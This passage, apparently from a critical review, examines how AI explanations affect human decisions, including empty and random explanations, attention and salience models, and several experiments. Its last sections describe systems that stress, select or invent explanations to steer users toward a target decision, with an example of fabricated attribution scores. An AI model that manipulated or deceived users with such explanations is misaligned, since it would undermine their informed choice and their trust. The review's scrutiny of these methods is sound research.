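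The theoretic value is the ideal agent's score with the features minus her score with only the prior, R(X) − R(∅). Here it is 80 − 50 = 30 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the explanation, so the value is the same for every explanation of a given task. Guo and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a researcher can find out whether the task leaves room for improvement before designing any explanation.

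The human-complementary value is the part of this that people are not already using. To find it, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal agent who cannot see the features but sees the decisions people make without the explanation. In the example, she can do no better than agree with the officer, so she is right 65 percent of the time. The human-complementary value is 80 − 65 = 15 points.

The behavioural value of an explanation is the change in people's actual scores when they get it. Measuring this requires an experiment that assigns the explanation at random. The value is +15 points when the highlight is on the useful figure and −7.5 points when it is elsewhere.

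These calculations assume that the application contains everything the officer knows. An officer who has interviewed the applicant may know more, and could beat an ideal agent who has only the application. Guo and colleagues suggest checking for this by giving the ideal agent the human decisions as well as the features. If the agent's score goes up, people knew something the features left out.

Highlighting the useful figure does as much as any explanation could in this task, but the officer learns nothing from it because they already knew how to read the figure. If the software breaks down and their attention falls back to half, they will again be right 65 percent of the time.

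A new officer might read the useful figure on every application without knowing whether a high value is a good or bad sign. This officer can only guess, and a highlight wouldn't help because they already give the figure their full attention. They would learn how to interpret it from a score with a plus or minus sign, if they had reason to trust the software. They would then be right 80 percent of the time, even after the software was switched off. An experiment that measured only the behavioural value would find an improvement for both officers but could not show that only the new one had learned anything.

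Guo and colleagues describe similar limits in general terms. The inattentive officer is close to what they call a misinformed agent, who receives a noisy version of the features. A misoptimizing agent has accurate beliefs but acts on them erratically. This agent could use an explanation to judge whether a prediction is likely to be right, for example by checking whether the important features are the ones they expected. An uninformed agent knows nothing about how the features or the predictions relate to the outcome, so they have no grounds for judging an explanation. They would need direct information about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. The new officer can learn from a plus sign only because they already have some reason to trust the software.

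In the example, the highlight's effect does not depend on whether it accurately reflects the model. If the software chose at random, with equal probability, between highlighting the useful figure and another one, the officer would be right (80 + 57.5) / 2 = 68.75 percent of the time, which is still better than without any highlight. This result depends on the invented numbers, in which highlighting the useful figure adds more attention to it than highlighting another figure takes away. But an explanation with no connection to the model can in principle improve decisions.

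### The three values in real data

Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays to estimate the theoretic value for the biopsy decision at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score. Examples of similar patients carried more information on their own than LIME or SHAP scores, but all of these explanations carried much less than the features. The researchers derived the human decisions by applying a rule to radiologists' reports, so the results show what an explanation could add but don't measure its effect on any doctor.

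They also reanalysed two experiments with real participants. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, their decisions captured about a fifth of the theoretic value. Highlighting the words that counted most raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 points. In the second, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, and explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

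Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted the failure on books and beers, because those explanations contained almost no information that people weren't already using. They made this argument after seeing the results. But highlighting words at random also helped people judge the hotel reviews, so an explanation that contains no information about the model may still work by changing how people read. Predicting that effect requires a model of attention as well as a measure of information.

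### Changing the weights

A simple model of attention gives each feature a weight. Suppose an officer puts a weight of +2 on income and −3 on debt and approves when the total is above zero. An applicant has an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.5, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The total is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.3, so the officer refuses. If a highlight raises the weight on income to 3, the total becomes 3 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.5 = +0.3 and the officer approves, although nothing about the applicant has changed.

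In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) built a model of this kind and tested it on people's decisions. They treat all AI assistance as a nudge, meaning that it changes how people weigh information. This definition is broader than Hansen's, since it includes a plain recommendation from an accurate system. In their model, a recommendation shifts all of a person's weights in one direction, toward the advice if the person trusts the system and away from it if not. The shift is larger when the system reports more confidence.

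For people who see only a highlight and no recommendation, Li and colleagues use a different rule. It combines one judgment from the highlighted features with another from the remaining features:

P = δ × H(highlighted features) + (1 − δ) × H(remaining features)

H adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, with a total of zero becoming 0.5. The person says yes if P is above 0.5. The number δ, also between 0 and 1, measures how much the person concentrates on what the software has highlighted. (The full model averages over a range of possible weights, because nobody can observe a person's weights directly.)

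With the officer's original weights, income alone gives a total of 1.2, which H converts to 0.77, and debt alone gives −1.5, which H converts to 0.18. If the software highlights income, the officer refuses when δ is below 0.54 and approves when it is above. For example, P is about 0.48 when δ is 0.5 and about 0.53 when δ is 0.6.

For someone whose weights are known, a δ of 0.5 always leads to the same decision as no highlight. The highlighted features count for more when δ is above 0.5 and for less when it is below.

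Li and colleagues keep the weights inside H fixed, so they assume that the highlight redirects attention without changing what people know about a feature's meaning. They also leave out any change in a person's judgment over a series of cases. If a participant reasonably concluded from the highlights that blood sugar matters more than they had thought, δ would be high, just as it would be for someone whose eye was only drawn to the colour. The model therefore can't be used to tell whether a highlight works as implicit advice, which is Levy's view, or by salience alone.

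### The diabetes experiment

Li and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge whether patients had diabetes. Each patient's profile listed gender, age, history of heart disease, body mass index, blood glucose and HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over several months). The workers practised on five patients, learning the right answer after each, then judged 30 more.

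Li and colleagues compared four groups, with 202 participants in total after excluding people who failed an attention check. One group worked without AI. A second saw the AI system's recommendation and its confidence from the start, and a third saw the recommendation only after making an initial decision. The fourth group, with 46 participants, saw no recommendation, only a highlight on the two features that SHAP identified as most influential. The AI system was right 87 percent of the time.

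Li and colleagues estimated the starting weights from the unaided group's decisions. These weights predicted an average person's decisions 67 percent of the time. For each person who received assistance, they used half of the person's decisions to estimate how strongly the assistance affected them, then predicted the other half. They compared their model with several standard prediction methods.

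| What participants saw | Decisions predicted by the nudge model | Decisions predicted by the best standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation from the start | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| Recommendation after an initial decision | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| Highlight only | 71.5% | 72.8% |

These figures show how often the models correctly predicted people's decisions about the patients, not how often those decisions were right. The nudge model did best for both kinds of recommendation. For highlights, it only roughly matched logistic regression, a standard method that learned each person's weights from scratch. The nudge model was slightly worse by two of the three measures Li and colleagues used and slightly better by the third.

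A tie is still a respectable result for the nudge model, because it estimates only one number per person and its performance dropped less than logistic regression's when there were fewer decisions to learn from. But the tie is weak evidence that highlights work as the equation describes. A more direct test would compare the model with a version in which δ is fixed at 0.5 for everyone, so that the highlight has no effect. Li and colleagues do not report that comparison.

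Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Those who solved none counted as intuitive, those who solved one or two as moderately reflective, and those who solved all three as reflective. In the highlight group, intuitive people had a significantly higher δ than moderately reflective people and a slightly higher δ than reflective people, but the second difference was not statistically significant. If highlights work on people who don't stop to think, the most reflective group should differ most from the intuitive one. With 46 people divided among three groups, the experiment may have been too small to show this.

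Recommendations produced the opposite pattern. Recommendations shown from the start influenced reflective people more than either of the other groups, as did recommendations that agreed with a person's initial decision. Li and colleagues suggest that reflective people may have noticed how accurate the system was, even though participants got no feedback on its performance. If that is right, a recommendation from an accurate system works more like evidence than like a nudge in Hansen's sense, while a highlight may be closer to a nudge.

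A model that predicts how people respond to an explanation can also help a designer choose the explanation that gets the response the designer wants. Researchers have since used models of human behaviour this way.

### Attention that costs effort

Li and colleagues took the idea of modelling nudges mathematically from *Optimal nudging*, by the psychologists Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020). The paper treats thinking as a series of steps that each take effort. People take another step only if they expect it to improve the decision enough to justify the effort, and a nudge makes some steps easier.

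Suppose a correct decision is worth 10 points to the officer. Reading the useful figure raises the chance of being right from 50 to 80 percent, so it is worth 3 points. If finding and reading it takes 4 points of effort, the officer does better to guess. If a highlight reduces the effort to 2 points, reading the figure becomes worthwhile. The officer makes no mistake in either case, but is not an Econ, for whom attention takes no effort. The highlight would be a nudge under Hansen's definition, which includes limited powers of thought, but not under one that requires a nudge to use failures of rationality.

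Callaway and colleagues tested their approach with a game in which people chose among six options, each with a payoff that depended on the colour of a ball. Some payoffs were hidden, and participants had to spend points on clicks to reveal them. An algorithm chose which payoffs would take fewer points to reveal. Participants made better choices with less effort with these nudges. Clicks make the effort of paying attention visible, but they are only a stand-in for the effort of reading a number already on the screen. A longer paper, *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (2023), extends the approach to defaults, suggested alternatives and highlighted information.

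The algorithm needs a goal, and Callaway and colleagues give formulas for several. It can maximise the quality of people's choices, with or without counting the effort they spend, or the probability that they choose one particular option. A bank could use the same method to help its officers judge applicants or to get more loans approved. The 2020 paper considers only nudges that make existing steps of thought take less effort, so it leaves out boosts, which give people new steps.

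### Attention that something captures

In Callaway and colleagues' model, people look where it is useful to look, but Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022) argue in *Salience* that some things attract attention automatically, whether or not they matter for the decision. They identify three causes: contrast with the alternatives, surprise compared with past experience, and prominence, meaning how easy something is to see or remember.

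In their model, the true value of an option is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by its proper weight. A person affected by salience also multiplies each weight by a factor that increases with the attribute's salience. One formula they often use for contrast or surprise divides the difference between a value and its reference point by the sum of the two. For surprise, the reference point is what the person remembers as normal.

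The applicant in the earlier example earns 80,000 dollars and owes 25,000. If the officer remembers typical applicants as earning 50,000 and owing 15,000, the surprise is 30/130, or 0.23, for the income and 10/40, or 0.25, for the debt. The debt stands out slightly more, even though it differs from the norm by only 10,000 dollars and the income differs by 30,000. This fits an officer who is inclined to refuse because the debt looks large. Highlighting the income makes it prominent and could make it stand out more than the debt.

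In some versions of the model, the total weight is fixed, so extra attention to one attribute reduces attention to the others. The officer with weights of 2 on income and 3 on debt has five units to distribute. If a highlight raises the weight on income to 3, only 2 are left for debt, and the applicant's total rises from −0.3 to 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = +0.8. This is a much larger effect than when the weight on debt stayed at 3.

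*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) applies the idea of salience to AI explanations. It argues that a feature stands out most when the explanation contradicts what the user believes about it, for example when the software counts a large debt in the applicant's favour. The conflict can draw the user's attention away from features they would normally consider and lead them to give the disputed one too much weight.

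People may also differ in what they find salient on the same screen. In *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice* (2026), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues model attention as depending on which past problems the current one resembles. An officer who once worked in debt collection might treat every application as a possible default and keep looking at the debt, whatever the software highlights.

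These models differ on whether a nudge requires a failure of reasoning. Frey and Ethayarajh describe another popular approach, Bayesian persuasion, in which someone chooses a rule for what information to reveal and the recipient, who knows the rule, responds with perfect rationality. A fully rational agent (an "Econ") would respond to such a nudge, as she would to a calorie label. In the salience models, by contrast, a nudge works by distorting the weights.

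Accurate information can cause this distortion. Bordalo and colleagues give the example of a salesman who sells a customer overpriced insurance by truthfully telling her that a smartphone can break. Similarly, a highlight that correctly identifies income as the system's main reason could worsen an officer's decision if the officer would otherwise have looked more carefully at the debt.

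## Experiments with explanations that carry no information

If people change their decisions after reading an explanation that tells them nothing, its content cannot be the reason. Researchers call these empty explanations "placebic", and they serve the same purpose as sugar pills in medical trials. The experiments work best with three groups, which get no explanation, an empty one or a real one. Comparing the empty explanation with none shows the effect of getting any reason at all, and comparing the real explanation with the empty one shows what the content adds. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), which examines how people behave when they believe a sham AI system is helping them, calls the first comparison a placebo study and the second a placebo-controlled study. An experiment that only compares a real explanation with none measures the two effects combined.

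### The copying machine

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the original experiment. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

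| Reason | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Empty | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Real | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script in which they agree to a favour if given any reason. For a large favour, the empty reason made no difference. They took this as a sign that people consider a reason's content when agreeing takes some effort. But the real reason's advantage for large favours was not statistically significant.

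The result is famous despite these small numbers. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, counted 1,514 citations and found recent ones that repeated the result without scepticism. The gap between 60 and 93 percent is a difference of five people. Langer and colleagues' significance test pools everyone who heard a reason, real or empty, but an exact test of the empty reason against no reason gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also report no significant interaction between the reason and the size of the favour, which would be the most direct evidence that empty reasons work only for small favours. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypotheses.

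Folkes ran a partial replication in four studies, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), and found that compliance varied with the kind of reason people heard. If people only registered that a reason was given, compliance should not have varied in this way.

Another of Langer and colleagues' experiments suggests that scripts depend on habit. The researchers mailed a pointless questionnaire to 40 doctors and to 40 people picked from the phone book. When the cover letter had a form the researchers expected to be familiar from business mail, such as a signed request, 55 percent of the doctors returned the questionnaire, compared with 32 percent without it. The familiar form did not raise the return rate among the people from the phone book. If empty AI explanations work by script, they should work best on people who have already seen many explanations.

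### A recommended salad

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) appears to be the first study to test empty explanations for an algorithm's recommendations. Its 30 participants used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. She liked salad least of all foods and would rather eat something else if this didn't affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

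Ten participants got no explanations. Ten got empty ones, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten got real explanations, which covered calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four in each of the other groups.

The questionnaire showed a similar pattern. Two people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, as did nine with empty explanations and all ten with real ones. Two people without explanations, eight with empty ones and six with real ones agreed that they felt they had understood how the app processed the data. The empty explanations gave people a feeling of understanding without telling them anything about the algorithm.

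Groups of ten are too small to measure an effect, though they can suggest one. When four people out of ten choose the salad, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. An exact test of four against zero gives a p-value of about 0.09. The two equal counts don't show that empty and real explanations are equally persuasive, because they are compatible with a difference of more than 35 percentage points in either direction. Eiband and colleagues therefore describe their results without testing them for significance. They also note that their sample lacked diversity, since everyone was German and had a background in IT, and that people might behave differently with other products, such as financial ones.

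The empty explanations did contain some information. Participants in one group read that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation" because the algorithm had calculated it. The reason is circular, but the promise of the best result is a claim about the diet, which mattered because the mother was willing to eat salad if the alternatives were much worse. All four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for her. They may have responded to the promise rather than the empty reason.

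### Words highlighted at random

Highlighting makes it easier to remove an explanation's content and leave everything else in place, because a computer can pick the highlighted words at random. Lai and Tan (2018) did this in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, the hotel review experiment that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. Each participant judged whether 20 reviews were genuine or fake, with about 80 participants in each group. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid workers had written the fake ones. The AI system, which added up a weight for every word, was right 87 percent of the time.

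The table combines the accuracy Lai and Tan report with the gains Guo and colleagues estimate, including 95 percent intervals. The figure for random highlights is the accuracy with the prediction alone plus the estimated gain.

| What participants saw with the review | Correct judgments | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% | |
| The AI's prediction | 61.9% | |
| Prediction and randomly highlighted words | about 69% | 7 (3 to 10) |
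| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% | 8 (4 to 11) |
| Prediction and the words that counted most | 72.5% | 10 (7 to 13) |
| Prediction and a statement that the AI is 87% accurate | 74.6% | |

(Guo and colleagues' main text attributes the real highlights to LIME. Their appendix and Lai and Tan's paper both describe them as the ten words with the largest weights in the model.)

The gains for similar reviews and real highlights match the differences in accuracy from the group that saw only the AI's prediction, so that group must be the comparison. Everyone who saw random highlights also saw the prediction, so the 7 points could come from following the AI more often. Participants could hardly tell fake reviews from genuine ones by themselves, and the AI was much better at it, so anything that made them follow it more often would also make them more accurate.

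A rough calculation shows how much of the gain this could explain. Suppose people follow the AI on a share f of the reviews, whether or not it is right. They are correct when they follow a right prediction or reject a wrong one:

accuracy = 0.87 × f + 0.13 × (1 − f)

Participants with random highlights followed the AI 73.4 percent of the time, which gives an accuracy of 67 percent. Participants with real highlights followed it 78.7 percent of the time, which gives 71 percent. Both calculated accuracies are within about two points of the actual results. The formula implies that participants who saw only the prediction followed the AI on about 66 percent of the reviews. Random highlights therefore seem to have raised the rate at which people followed the AI by about 7 percentage points, and real highlights by another 5. The second difference was statistically significant, so the content of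 the highlights had an effect, but random highlights were enough to produce more than half of the total increase.

Lai and Tan had no group that saw random highlights without a prediction, so we can't tell from their experiment whether random highlighting makes people read a review more carefully. Real highlights without a prediction improved accuracy slightly, perhaps because participants had seen three practice reviews with the answers. One participant noticed that the fake practice review used "my" and "I" a lot, and looked for those words afterwards.

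Another result from the same experiment suggests that people follow advice more when it comes with any supporting detail. Lai and Tan told some participants that the AI was about 50 percent accurate, which is no better than a coin toss when there are two possible answers. These participants still judged more reviews correctly than participants who were told nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that the system was "correct 5 out of 10 times".

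Following AI advice more often improves accuracy only if the advice is good. In an experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses. Explanations that were meant to be informative raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and reduced it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. They made good and bad advice more persuasive by almost the same amount. Effects of this size would raise overall accuracy by about 3 points with a system that is right 87 percent of the time, and lower it slightly with one that is right half the time.

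### Explanations that changed nothing

A larger experiment found no such effect. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of people in photographs. Some also saw an AI system's guess, either alone or with a saliency map, which colours the parts of the picture that most influenced the guess. The real maps highlighted details such as the areas around the eyes. A second kind came from a model that Chu and colleagues had trained on doctored photographs to make it rely on the background. A third kind was random and designed to miss the face.

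People who guessed ages alone were off by 10.0 years on average, and those who saw the AI's guess were off by 8.4. With a map added, the average error was 8.0 years for real maps, 8.5 for background maps and 8.7 for random ones. None of the maps made a statistically significant difference to accuracy, or to how close people's guesses were to the AI's. Participants rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the real ones. One participant noticed that the system was poor at recognising faces, but thought the ages sounded "mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

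The experiment had a good chance of detecting a one-year difference in accuracy, but it doesn't rule out every effect on reliance. Given the confidence intervals, the random maps could have moved people's guesses away from the AI's by up to about a year and a half.

Several differences could explain why random highlights increased reliance on the AI for hotel reviews but not for faces. People can easily see that a coloured patch on a wall is a mistake in a task about faces, but few know which words give away a fake review. Chu and colleagues also described the model's performance to everyone in these groups, while Lai and Tan's participants saw the highlights without any statement of accuracy. In Lai and Tan's experiment, real highlights increased reliance about as much as the statement that the system was 87 percent accurate. Perhaps people take highlights as a sign that a system is reliable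 when they have no better evidence, and ignore them otherwise. Adding random highlights to a screen that already states the system's accuracy would test this.

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, found that the maps more often left performance unchanged than improved it. It also found that the maps led people to infer that the AI was correct, even when its predictions were wrong or uncertain.

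In an experiment with pop songs, fewer people followed an AI when it explained its predictions. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last. Participants read the lyrics, heard 20 seconds of each song and chose an answer. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI system, which was right only half the time, and could change their answers.

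Half of the participants also saw what Spillner and colleagues call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but have no connection to how the system works. The researchers picked a random line of the lyrics and asked ChatGPT to explain the prediction as if that line had influenced it most. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, which the system supposedly had no information about, but nobody remarked on this. Bogus explanations give false information rather than none, like an explanation that wrongly names income as the reason for a loan recommendation.

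Seven of the 40 people with bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without. This is weak evidence that the explanations discouraged people from switching, because the difference was not statistically significant. People in both groups switched in only about 8 percent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, so the experiment could hardly have detected an effect in either direction. Before the AI's predictions appeared, the group with explanations had also taken longer over its first choices and got more of them right (70 percent against 63), so its members may have had better reasons to keep their answers.

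On a questionnaire, participants given bogus explanations nevertheless reported slightly more trust in the AI than the others did. Only 31 people filled it in, so this difference may be due to chance. If it is real, researchers who only asked about trust would have concluded that the explanations were persuasive, even though people followed the AI no more often with them than without.

### Empty and useful explanations in chess

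None of these experiments tested whether people could do better afterwards without help. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with chess puzzles. Participants practised on up to ten puzzles about forks (attacking two pieces at once) and pins (attacking a piece that shields a more valuable one), then solved up to five more alone. During practice, an assistant recommended a move whenever they made a mistake. One group got only the recommendation. A second group also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third group instead got what the researchers call an actionable explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

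The score for each puzzle depended on the number of moves and the time taken:

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

Someone who needed two moves and 30 seconds would score 0.129, and someone who needed two moves and 48 seconds would score 0.102.

| Explanation | Average score in practice | Average score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

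During practice, people with empty explanations did significantly better than people with none. In the test, they did significantly worse than people who had read actionable explanations. Empty explanations seem to have improved performance while the assistant was there without teaching people anything they could use later. One would expect this from a nudge, but the practice scores do not show why people did better. They might have accepted the recommended moves more readily, or just worked faster.

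The actionable explanations did not lead to significantly better test scores than no explanation, so the experiment does not prove that they taught anybody anything. Shymanski and colleagues also excluded test attempts that were incomplete, took more than five minutes or had more than ten mistakes. This left 208 of the 371 attempts and 70 of the 97 people. If the explanations affected who gave up, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

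Shymanski and colleagues expected any explanation to satisfy people more than none, but satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants also didn't see significantly more explanatory power in the actionable explanations than in the empty ones. Designers who chose between these explanations based on people's opinions of them would have had no reason to prefer the actionable ones.

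### What an empty explanation can isolate

If an empty explanation changes people's choices, the change doesn't require content, but this doesn't prove that a real explanation with the same effect works the same way. In the nutrition experiment, four people chose the salad after real explanations and four after empty ones, but the two groups gave different reasons. Those who read the real explanations said they followed the recommendation because the system was very certain.

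Random highlights falsely indicate that certain words influenced the system. Lai and Tan's participants had no particular reason to suspect that the highlights were misleading, so the highlights may have deceived them rather than nudged them in Hansen's sense. A circular sentence isn't false in this way, although it may still imply that somebody has checked the case.

Compared with no explanation, an empty one also puts more text on the screen and takes time to read, and in the chess experiment the rest of the screen blurred while it appeared. A fourth group could read an equally long sentence that isn't a reason. For example, some loan officers might see "Approval recommended because the application qualifies", and others "Approval recommended for the application that arrived on Tuesday". If both groups approved equally often, the form of a reason would not be what persuaded them.

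Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare new explanations with empty ones as well as with none. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compares three kinds of explanation (texts, bar charts and highlights) with no explanation, but not with empty ones. Among participants without experience of AI who read the texts, 76.7 percent trusted the AI's suggestion when it was right and 73.3 percent when it was wrong. For participants with experience, the figures were 51.1 and 36.9 percent. The inexperienced participants may have been persuaded by the content of the texts or only by their presence. A group that read empty texts of the same length could have shown which.

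## Experiments with explanations chosen or altered to steer the user

Random highlights can make people follow an AI system more often, but they are not chosen to produce a particular decision. Other researchers have built software that predicts how a person will react to each possible explanation and then shows the one most likely to produce the decision its designer wants. Some of these systems only choose among existing explanations or emphasize some of them. Others change the explanations so that they no longer describe the AI model accurately. Changing the emphasis may be a nudge in Hansen's sense, but giving a false account of the model may be deception instead.

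### A robot that stresses some arguments

In *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) review Nudge-XAI, their explainable AI (XAI) design based on libertarian paternalism.

Nudge-XAI uses two models. A user model estimates how likely the user is to make each decision, given the situation and how the explanations are presented. A second model determines the AI's preferred decision without considering the user. The software then simulates the available presentations and picks the one that brings the user's predicted decision closest to the AI's.

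Suppose a trader can sell a stock or keep it, and the AI's model gives selling a probability of 90 percent. The user model predicts a 40 percent chance that the trader will sell if the software stresses nothing, 60 percent if it stresses the argument that the price will fall, and 30 percent if it stresses the argument that the price will rise. The software stresses the argument for a fall because 60 percent is closest to the AI's 90 percent. The trader still gets both arguments and makes the decision.

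Fukuchi and Yamada built two versions. DynEmph works as in this example, with a robot that stresses some of the explanations. X-Selector decides which explanations to show, so the trader might never see the argument that the price will rise. Leaving out an argument changes what people know as well as what they notice. It would also mislead an Econ who had no other source for the argument and didn't know how the software chose.

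*From Text to Trust* (2025) also relies on selection. To nudge people toward a target decision about someone's income or risk of reoffending, an algorithm chose among analyses written by a language model. It picked analyses that supported the AI's recommendation significantly more often when the recommendation was correct than when it was wrong. The gap was even larger between cases where the recommendation matched the target and cases where it didn't. The analyses people saw therefore depended more on the target decision than on whether the AI was right.

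Fukuchi and Yamada tested DynEmph in a stock-trading simulation. Participants started with a million yen of virtual money and traded for 45 simulated days. Each day they saw the opening price, a price chart and the AI's forecast, which gave the probabilities that the price would rise by more than 2 percent, fall by more than 2 percent or stay in between. GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, had written explanations for all three outcomes. To stress an explanation, a robot spoke in a higher tone, swung its left arm repeatedly and lit up the LEDs around its eyes. The robot could stress any combination of the three explanations, or none, so the software chose from eight possible presentations.

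The AI's preferred trades came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a strategy by trial and error. Anyone who copied them would have earned 90,000 yen, more than most participants made. Putting all the money into the stock at the start and holding it would have lost 32,500 yen.

Afterwards, Fukuchi and Yamada used a clustering algorithm to sort the 51 participants into four groups with similar trades.

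| Group | People | Closeness to the AI's preferred trades | Final assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aligned | 16 | Closest | Highest |
| Cautious | 10 | Third | Second |
| Delayed | 14 | Second | Third |
| Contrarian | 11 | Furthest | Lowest |

The AI-aligned group stayed close to the AI's preferred trades throughout. The Cautious group traded the least and often didn't buy when the AI favoured buying. The Delayed group moved in the same direction as the AI but too slowly, and lost money when the AI's preferred holdings dropped steeply on days 10 to 12 and 16 to 18. In the first half of the simulation, the Contrarian group tended to do the opposite of what the AI favoured.

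The Delayed group agreed with the AI more than the Cautious group did but ended up with less money. Agreement is therefore a poor measure of decision quality, even when the AI's strategy is good.

Fukuchi and Yamada's cluster analysis can't support their claim that the AI-aligned group benefited most from the nudges. All 51 people had the robot that stressed explanations, so the analysis has no comparison group whose robot stressed nothing. The 16 people in the AI-aligned group may have been inclined to trade that way anyway, and done well because the strategy did. For the same reason, we don't know whether the robot made the Contrarian group avoid the AI's preferred trades or just had no effect on them. Running the simulation with a robot that stressed explanations at random would help answer both questions.

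If the stress did change people's trades, attention is the likeliest cause, because the robot left the wording of the explanations alone. A trader might also have taken the swinging arm as a hint about which argument the system found most convincing, which would fit Levy's view that nudges are implicit advice. False content is not needed for either. (GPT-4V's explanations may not describe how the forecasting model really works, but that is equally true of the ones the robot didn't stress.)

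### Whether varied trades show freedom

Fukuchi and Yamada conclude from the differences in how people traded that Nudge-XAI "embraced freedom of choice". The variety does show that nobody had to follow the AI. Eleven people went against it for weeks, and ten traded in their own way and came second. *Nudge* requires a nudge to be easy to avoid, and this one evidently was for these people.

But people in the simulation chose for themselves whether to buy, sell or hold, so their trades would have varied even if they had ignored the robot. The clustering may also make the variety look more orderly than it was, because the researchers set the algorithm to find four groups. It would have returned four groups with different trading patterns even if people had differed much less.

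Freedom of choice also belongs to individuals, so the 16 people who followed the AI most closely were not made freer by the 11 who did the opposite. Their freedom depended on whether they could have recognised the influence and decided against it. According to Fukuchi and Yamada's description, the screen showed the forecast and the explanations, but not the trade that the software was steering people toward. A loan officer who sees the word "approve" knows what the software recommends, whereas these traders would have had to work it out from the robot's gestures.

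The claim about freedom also conflicts with the purpose of the system. Fukuchi and Yamada write that with perfect guidance a user's results should match those of the AI's strategy. Everyone would then trade in nearly the same way, so the variety they cite as evidence of freedom also shows how far the robot's guidance fell short. They treat the Contrarian group both as a sign that people were free and as a case of misplaced distrust that the system should correct. They suggest a stronger nudge for the Delayed group when a decision is urgent, and a weaker one for the Contrarian group so that it doesn't backfire. If these changes worked, users' choices would vary less, which would weaken the evidence for freedom.

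The Contrarian group's trades moved somewhat closer to the AI's over the 45 days. Fukuchi and Yamada interpret this as people "spontaneously" relying on the system more, but the robot's purpose was to bring people's trades closer to the AI's, so it is hard to see how the researchers could tell a spontaneous change from a successful nudge.

The researchers propose a better test: make the AI's strategy unreliable and see whether users abandon it. They expect varied behaviour to protect users as a group, because not everyone will make the AI's mistakes. This would limit the losses of a bank that employs all the traders, but it would do less for the traders who lost money by following the AI. Another test would be to tell some participants how the robot decides what to stress. If those who had followed it most closely then traded differently, they probably wouldn't have accepted its influence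 had they known about it.

### Invented attributions

The robot in DynEmph left explanations intact, but Li and Yin (2024) replaced the AI's explanations in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Earlier researchers had altered explanations by hand. Li and Yin cite Lakkaraju and Bastani, who found that changes such as hiding sensitive features could mislead people into trusting a model.

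Li and Yin recorded the decisions 272 people made when shown an AI recommendation and feature attributions. Some attributions were real SHAP or LIME scores, and in others the researchers had randomly removed or exaggerated some of the scores. They trained a neural network on these records to predict people's decisions, and its predictions were right 65 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the task. They then used the network to search for scores that would make a target decision as likely as possible.

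The search didn't use the AI model, so the scores it produced were made up rather than exaggerated from the real ones. The recommendation stayed the same, and the researchers set up the search so that the scores would still favour it on balance. In the loan example, the true scores were +15 for income and −10 for debt. To steer the officer towards refusal, the software could show +11 and −10 instead. The total still favours approval, but only just, and the officer may decide that such a close case isn't worth the risk. To steer the officer towards approval, the software could show +15 and −1.

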